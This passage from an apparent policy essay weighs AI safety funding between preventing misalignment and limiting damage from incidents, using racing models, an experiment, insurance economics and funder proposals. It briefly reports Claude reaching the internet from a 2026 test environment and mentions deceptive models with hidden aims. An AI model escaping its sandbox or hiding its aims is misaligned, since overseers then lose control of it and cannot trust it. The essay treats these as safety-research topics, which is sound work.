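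But in the same model, faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh count institutions' preparedness, along with alignment research, as part of that progress. Steady improvement in a country's ability to handle AI emergencies might therefore encourage companies to wait for further improvement, while a sudden one-off reduction in danger might encourage them to race.

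An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) points the other way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback for anyone who won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

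Participants facing a maximum risk of 60% made unsafe choices about as often as those facing 90%. They reacted much more to their opponents, and were more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices. If AI companies behave like this, damage limitation that removes a third of the risk may hardly affect how fast they go. But the participants were playing a game, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in a real race everyone could suffer.

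OpenAI's decision to let its agents continue in June 2026 suggests that companies can be careless even when they have few ways to limit the damage, but it doesn't show how they would act if they had better ones.

Insurers have long faced the same problem. According to Ehrlich and Becker, whose work the blog Healthcare Economist explains, insurance discourages people from protecting themselves when the insurer cannot see what they do. When the insurer can see it, careful customers pay less. If the chance of a loss is *p*, a fair price for each dollar of cover is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 11 cents at 10% and 5 cents at 5%. Halving the risk roughly halves the premium, so even a fully insured customer has a reason to be careful.

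O'Brien and colleagues proposed a mutual fund for developers that withdraw a dangerous model. Such a fund could inspect its members' training and testing, charge careless members more, and refuse to pay companies that had skipped their own checks.

Some safety measures are also worth having even if they make people less careful. In *Public and private incentives for self-protection*, Salanié and Treich (2020) point out that people with face masks may go out more during an epidemic, which raises everyone's risk, but that the masks also protect others. Battiston and Menegatti (2023), in *Interaction in prevention*, argue that requiring masks can be justified even if some people then take less care. A rule that every AI company must have a working shutdown system looks similar, because most of the people it protects are outside the company and have no say in how recklessly it behaves.

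### Work that serves both aims

Much useful work serves both prevention and damage limitation. An auditor who can find hidden aims in a model can help stop its release, examine it after an incident, or check whether retraining has removed the fault. Logs that cannot be altered help investigators, and developers can use them to see which behaviour their training rewards. A company that releases a model in stages may find a fault before most people are exposed to it, and it gives hospitals and other users time to prepare.

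Disclosure about models that companies use only internally would also help with both prevention and damage limitation. Responders would know which systems existed before one of them caused trouble. Disclosure would also support restraint, which Fudenberg and Koh find is harder to sustain when rivals learn of each other's progress only after a delay, because a company can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

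Auditing probably has the strongest case for extra funding, though some of its supporters stand to gain from it. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems among their ten most important projects. Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and security tests to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from the recommendations. RAND asked its reviewers to check for bias. Irregular also provided the test environment from which Claude reached the internet in 2026, which shows that specialists' work needs checking too.

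Supporters of damage limitation can also reply that failures are the best source of lessons for prevention. A company that stops an incident early, keeps the evidence and finds the cause can train its next model differently. In the worked example, at *h* = 0.8, a unit spent on prevention cuts the risk by 10%, and a unit spent on response cuts it by about 3%. But if the lessons from well-handled incidents also reduced *c* by 7%, response would match prevention even at that value of *h*.

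Whether 7% is realistic depends on how much recoverable failures have in common with irrecoverable ones, which is the main point Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute. It also depends on what happens after the incident. If a company restores its service and deletes the logs, *g* may fall but *c* stays the same. People with a high estimate of *h* should therefore object least to the part of response funding that pays for investigation.

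Investigators also need companies to be honest with them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want people to be accountable for creating catastrophic risks, but warn that fear of blame leads some people to hide those risks. A regulator could punish concealment much more heavily than the original mistake, and share the technical findings before a court decides who was at fault.

### What a laboratory, a government and a charity should each pay for

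Funders differ in what they can do and in whose losses they count, so no single division of effort suits them all. The table lists projects that seem to suit each funder.

| Funder | Prevention | Damage limitation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Training that does not reward cheating or probing; tests before internal use | A full list of running models and their descendants; practised shutdowns and rollbacks | Live monitoring; logs that agents cannot edit |
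| Government | Common limits on the speed of development; required tests | National drills; agreed contacts at cloud, network and power companies; backups for hospitals | Independent incident investigations; disclosure of internal models |
| Charitable funder | Alignment methods that companies neglect | Playbooks for misalignment; research on repairing faults that nobody planted | Audits by people who do not depend on AI companies for income |

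Unlike outsiders, a laboratory can change how it trains its models, so it can probably reduce *c* with less effort than anyone else. Most of its research should therefore go into prevention. But a lot of damage limitation is ordinary engineering and needs few researchers. A few engineers could keep the kind of list of running models that OpenAI seems to have lacked in July 2026, and practise switching those models off, without taking anyone away from alignment research. These look like the low-effort early projects that should come first however the effort is divided.

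An unregulated laboratory will probably spend too little on both prevention and damage limitation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize, each of which bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the main scenario, they have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety would lower the chance to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share of computing power used to make models more capable would lower it to 4.1%. These figures depend on an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but the gap between them is large enough that a government should take such a limit seriously.

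Only governments could make such a limit binding on every company. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed and has no penalties, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race. An agreement on speed may therefore be the most valuable form of prevention for a government, with more safety research as a useful addition.

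Prevention may also get harder for governments as AI gets cheaper to build. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator that can closely supervise five developers probably can't do the same for five hundred. Response and resilience depend much less on knowing who built a system, so their share of public spending should grow with the number of developers.

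Governments often cannot buy insurance against the disasters they fear most. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply Ehrlich and Becker's distinction to countries in this position. The published version, *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity*, reports that countries tend to misallocate their spending. This could easily happen with AI if one agency tests models, another handles emergencies, and no one compares what additional funding would achieve in each.

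Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, with most of the rest going to reducing emissions. The split for AI need not be the same. Climate change is already happening and is mostly gradual, so people know what they have to adapt to, while AI emergencies may never come or may leave no time for a response. But the example shows that governments can fund both prevention and adaptation without conceding that prevention has failed.

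A charitable funder should focus mainly on work that others neglect. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year, 95% of it on prevention, and a funder with another $50 million believes prevention should get 80%. If the funder splits its own money 80 to 20, the field's overall split barely changes. If it gives everything to damage limitation, spending on that work doubles to $100 million, which is still less than a tenth of the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' advice to spread money over every layer applies to the field as a whole, and a small funder can follow it by supporting the most underfunded layer.

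Modest funding could make a visible difference to damage limitation. Coefficient Giving expected to spend roughly $40 million on a single call for technical AI safety research that closed in April 2025. Roughly $4 million might pay for a team to write and test playbooks for misalignment incidents, or to study how well retraining works on faults that arose by accident. Funders could also invite work on prevention and damage limitation together, as Coefficient Giving did in 2026 when it sought proposals to prevent engineered biological threats or to improve the response "should prevention fail". A similar call for AI would also show how many capable groups want to do this work. If only a few good proposals arrived, the funder would do better to train people before spending the whole sum.

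A funder who thinks most catastrophes would be irrecoverable should choose differently. At *h* = 0.8 or above, faster rollbacks and better drills do little about the outcomes that matter most. Audits designed to catch a deceptive model and investigations of early failures would still be worth funding. Physical off switches would be too, if engineers install them in advance, because they might make some irrecoverable failures recoverable and so reduce *h*.
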